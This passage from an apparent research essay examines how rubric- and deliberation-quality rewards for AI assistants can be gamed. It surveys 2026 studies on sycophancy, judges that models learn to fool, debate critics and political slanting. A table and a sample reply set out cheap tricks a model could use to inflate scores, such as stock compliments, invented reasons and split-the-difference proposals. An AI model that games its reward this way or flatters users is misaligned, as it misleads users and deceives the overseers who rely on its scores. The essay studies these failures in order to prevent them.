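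Under the political article, both constructive and curious comments made the section seem more informative, trustworthy and interesting, and less likely to be hostile to newcomers. Trustworthiness, for example, rose from 1.89 to about 2.3. Readers were no more likely to say they would return, and several found the constructive comments tiresomely long. Personal stories made no significant difference under this article. Effects were weaker under the restaurant guide, where readers who wanted recommendations had little use for questions.

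The results for curiosity are a useful contrast to AQuA, which gives questions a negative weight. They also show that quality scores can do some good when the optimization pressure is mild. Picking the top ten of the political article's 1,317 comments was quite selective, but the commenters had not written with the classifier in mind. If they found out what it rewarded, some would start to write for it, and training pushes a model to do this from the beginning.

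### 329 criteria with adjustable weights

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) show how a developer could build a reward from many separate criteria and still see what each one contributes. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a long public document about how the model should behave, into 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty, helping with harmful acts and giving needlessly harsh feedback. They kept only the 89 that were relevant enough to their experiments.

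The researchers worked with three open models of 12 to 20 billion parameters. Each model scored candidate replies on the criteria and also ranked them using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then calculated the weights for the criteria that best predicted the rankings. To change a model's behaviour, they adjusted a weight by hand, picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, and trained the model to imitate those replies.

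The weights for one of the models, Gemma 3, showed that its rankings had favoured sycophancy, although the constitution tells Claude to avoid it. The researchers could see the positive weight and replace it with a penalty. They might not have noticed the problem with an ordinary reward model, which gives a single number without an explanation.

The judge scored sycophancy by comparing the reply with new replies to an altered version of the message, such as one without the user's opinion. In the tests, each model rated the same text twice, once after the user said they liked it and once after they said they disliked it. Penalising sycophancy greatly reduced the gap between the two ratings in all three models. The penalty also worked on arguments, although training had included only poems and mathematical solutions. Some of the gap remained, partly because the judge's scores were imprecise.

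A developer could add DQI indicators to such a list but would need to rewrite some of them first. Gaebler and colleagues want each criterion to describe a single behaviour, and the DQI's counterargument scale combines two, mentioning an argument and valuing it. The developer could replace the scale with one criterion for answering the argument and another for describing it fairly.

Developers could also use this method to slant a model politically. The researchers moved all three models to the right by giving more weight to conservative arguments and less to liberal ones, and the shift extended to topics they had left out of the training. This is a good reason for developers to publish the weights they give to different kinds of argument.

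Changing one weight mostly did not affect other behaviour, which is encouraging. But the researchers chose from fixed sets of candidate replies, so the models could not search for replies that fool the judge. Gaebler and colleagues say that reinforcement learning might still lead models to do so.

### How a model could game each indicator

The shortcuts in this table are predictions, because nobody has trained an assistant on the DQI. Experiments with related scores or instructions support some of them, and the rest are based only on the coding rules.

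| Indicator | A cheap way to raise the score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Participation, adapted for assistants | End a one-sided reply with "but it's your decision" | Inferred |
| Level of justification | Add a second reason, true or not | Observed with other criteria: Mahmoud and colleagues' model made more claims, and more false ones |
| Content of justifications | Add "and that's best for the whole city" | Inferred |
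| Respect toward groups | Praise pensioners in one sentence | Inferred |
| Respect toward demands | Call every proposal reasonable | Inferred |
| Respect toward counterarguments | Compliment the argument without answering it, or pick a weak one to answer | Inferred, though models already overpraise users' moral arguments |
| Constructive politics | Propose doing half of whatever is in dispute | Inferred; the closest observation is that Ziegenbein and colleagues' model sometimes neutralised a writer's position |

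A model could combine most of these in one reply: "Vote for the ban. It means fewer accidents and cleaner air, which is best for the whole city, and our pensioners deserve safe streets. You raise an important issue about your customers, and wanting to keep the street open is perfectly reasonable. The council could start by banning cars on alternate days." This reply gets the top code on every indicator except participation, which measures something else. Yet it gives the shopkeeper no information about her shop or the bridge, and with a few words changed it would work for a new airport or a sugar tax. High scores for monologues, in which agents heard nobody else, suggest that a judge might not notice how generic the reply is.

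Coders score only demands, which creates another problem. If an explanation without a demand earns nothing, the model will learn to tell everyone how to vote. If the developer instead gives unscored replies an average reward, the model can avoid a low score by never recommending anything. Scoring explanations as well, as the adapted index would, removes both incentives.

Respect may be the hardest indicator to reward safely, because asking for more of it can change a model's verdict. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) studied replies to people who had described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. They told Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash to be more receptive, that is, to acknowledge the other person's view and look for common ground, even while disagreeing. The models did so, but also sided with the user more. Because the study used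 instructions rather than training, it shows only that the two behaviours are connected.

Penalising all kind language would also be a mistake. Isley and colleagues rewrote people's blunt comments to be more receptive while keeping the verdict that the user was wrong, and the new versions scored worse on common measures of sycophancy. Yet 200 participants rated the rewritten comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale and thought the user would be more likely to listen to them. Participants who agreed that the user was wrong also preferred the rewritten comments.

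### Caps and second judges

A cap or a minimum level can also limit the harm from overrated replies. Suppose the judge in the earlier example scores no reply above 7, and the developer breaks ties at random. Good and overrated replies now tie, and only one in eleven of the replies scored 7 is overrated. When the developer chooses from 64 replies, the average true quality of the chosen reply is 6.73, compared with 4.82 without the cap.

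This is a large improvement for such a simple change, but it works only because overrated replies are rare. If they were as common as good ones, true quality would be 5.5. A cap also does nothing about the template above, which would pass almost any minimum a developer might set.

A second judge can show when the first judge's scores no longer reflect the quality of the answers. Mahmoud and colleagues needed one because the weak judge's scores kept rising until the end of training, long after the answers had stopped improving. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs a similar check every 20 steps, using a stronger judge from a different model family and questions from outside the training set.

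However, the second judge may make the same kinds of mistakes as the first. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions of each kind. Two judges that apply the DQI will both reward a compliment, because its instructions tell them to. At least one judge should therefore compare replies without seeing the index, and people should do the same for a sample. The developer must also keep the second judge's scores out of the training, because otherwise the model can learn to fool both judges.

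*Rubric Dropout* also proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each training step, so that the list keeps changing. This should help when a shortcut depends on a particular combination of criteria. It seems less promising for the DQI, where each indicator has its own shortcut. For example, the phrase "You raise an important issue" would still earn points whenever the counterargument scale was in use.

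In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give an AI judge a known bias and observe how a model in training finds and exploits it. A developer could use the same method to check planned tests in advance, by giving the judge a bias toward compliments and seeing whether the tests detect the model exploiting it.

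### Accuracy checks and an opposing critic

If only inferences with true premises count, inventing a second reason no longer raises the reward. But Lamparth's result suggests that training would then encourage something else, most likely claims that are hard to check. No fact-check could refute a claim such as "The ban could change the character of the centre". The developer could require at least one reason that the user can verify, such as one based on the engineers' report.

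Another possibility is to reward a critic for finding faults. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on mathematics problems, where they could compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to convince a weaker judge that its solutions were correct. Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while its reward kept rising. When the model also played a critic, which earned more reward if the judge rejected the solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up much better as training continued. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

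For the shopkeeper's question, a critic could point out that the plan exempts ambulances, or that the reply praised her argument but never answered it. The second criticism is especially useful because a fact-checker would miss it. But the critic can learn to manipulate the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. A critic could probably manipulate the judge more easily on political questions than on mathematical ones, because it can nearly always claim that a political reply left something out.

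### Comparing replies across users

The most direct remedy for flattery is to include the comparison of replies in the reward. Isley and colleagues give a simple measure. They present each situation twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account of the same events in the third person:

$$\text{Syc}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(\pi(s_{\text{FP}}),\,\pi(s_{\text{TP}}))\big].$$

Here $s_{\text{FP}}$ is the first-person version and $s_{\text{TP}}$ the third-person version. $R$ is 1 if the model blames the user less when the user is the one asking, 0 if it blames them more, and ½ if the verdict is the same. A model that treats both versions alike scores 0.5 on average. If it blamed the user less in 30 cases out of 100, more in 10 and the same in 60, it would score 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60.

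Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47, which rose to 0.56 when the researchers told it to be more receptive. When they had it write its reply first and then revise the tone without changing the verdict, it became much more receptive and scored 0.48. A developer could follow the same order in training, first rewarding the substance of the advice and then rewarding a respectful revision only if the advice stays the same.

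A developer could compare replies to the shopkeeper and the cyclist in the same way. Using this comparison as a reward takes a lot of compute, because each reply must be compared with at least one other. It also can't detect mistakes that the assistant makes with every user. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their model became less accurate as it became more consistent, although they measured consistency when the order of the options changed, not when the user changed.

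### Rewarding effects on people

In principle, a developer could reward an assistant for a reply's effect on the user rather than for the reply itself. For example, the developer could reward the assistant if residents who had used it gave better reasons at a public meeting. People did give better reasons after seven minutes with Li and colleagues' chatbot. Stock compliments would then earn no reward unless they helped users give better reasons.

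Training requires a score for every reply, but a group discussion yields one result for several whole conversations, days or weeks later, and that result also depends on who else is in the group. The developer would therefore have to train a model to predict each reply's effect on the discussion. The Habermas Machine already uses a model to predict participants' endorsement, and Hackenburg and colleagues used one to predict persuasion. But the prediction is another imperfect score, and the assistant could exploit its errors.

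It also matters which effect is rewarded. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) argues that endorsement is not enough, and that people must also be able to trace how a system represents their contributions and to contest it. Rewarding the assistant for changing residents' opinions would train it to persuade. Rewarding it for how residents talk afterwards is safer, but it could still increase that reward by giving them a script. The shopkeeper might then arrive at the meeting with two complete reasons, an appeal to the common good and a compliment for the council, but be unable to answer a question about the bridge.
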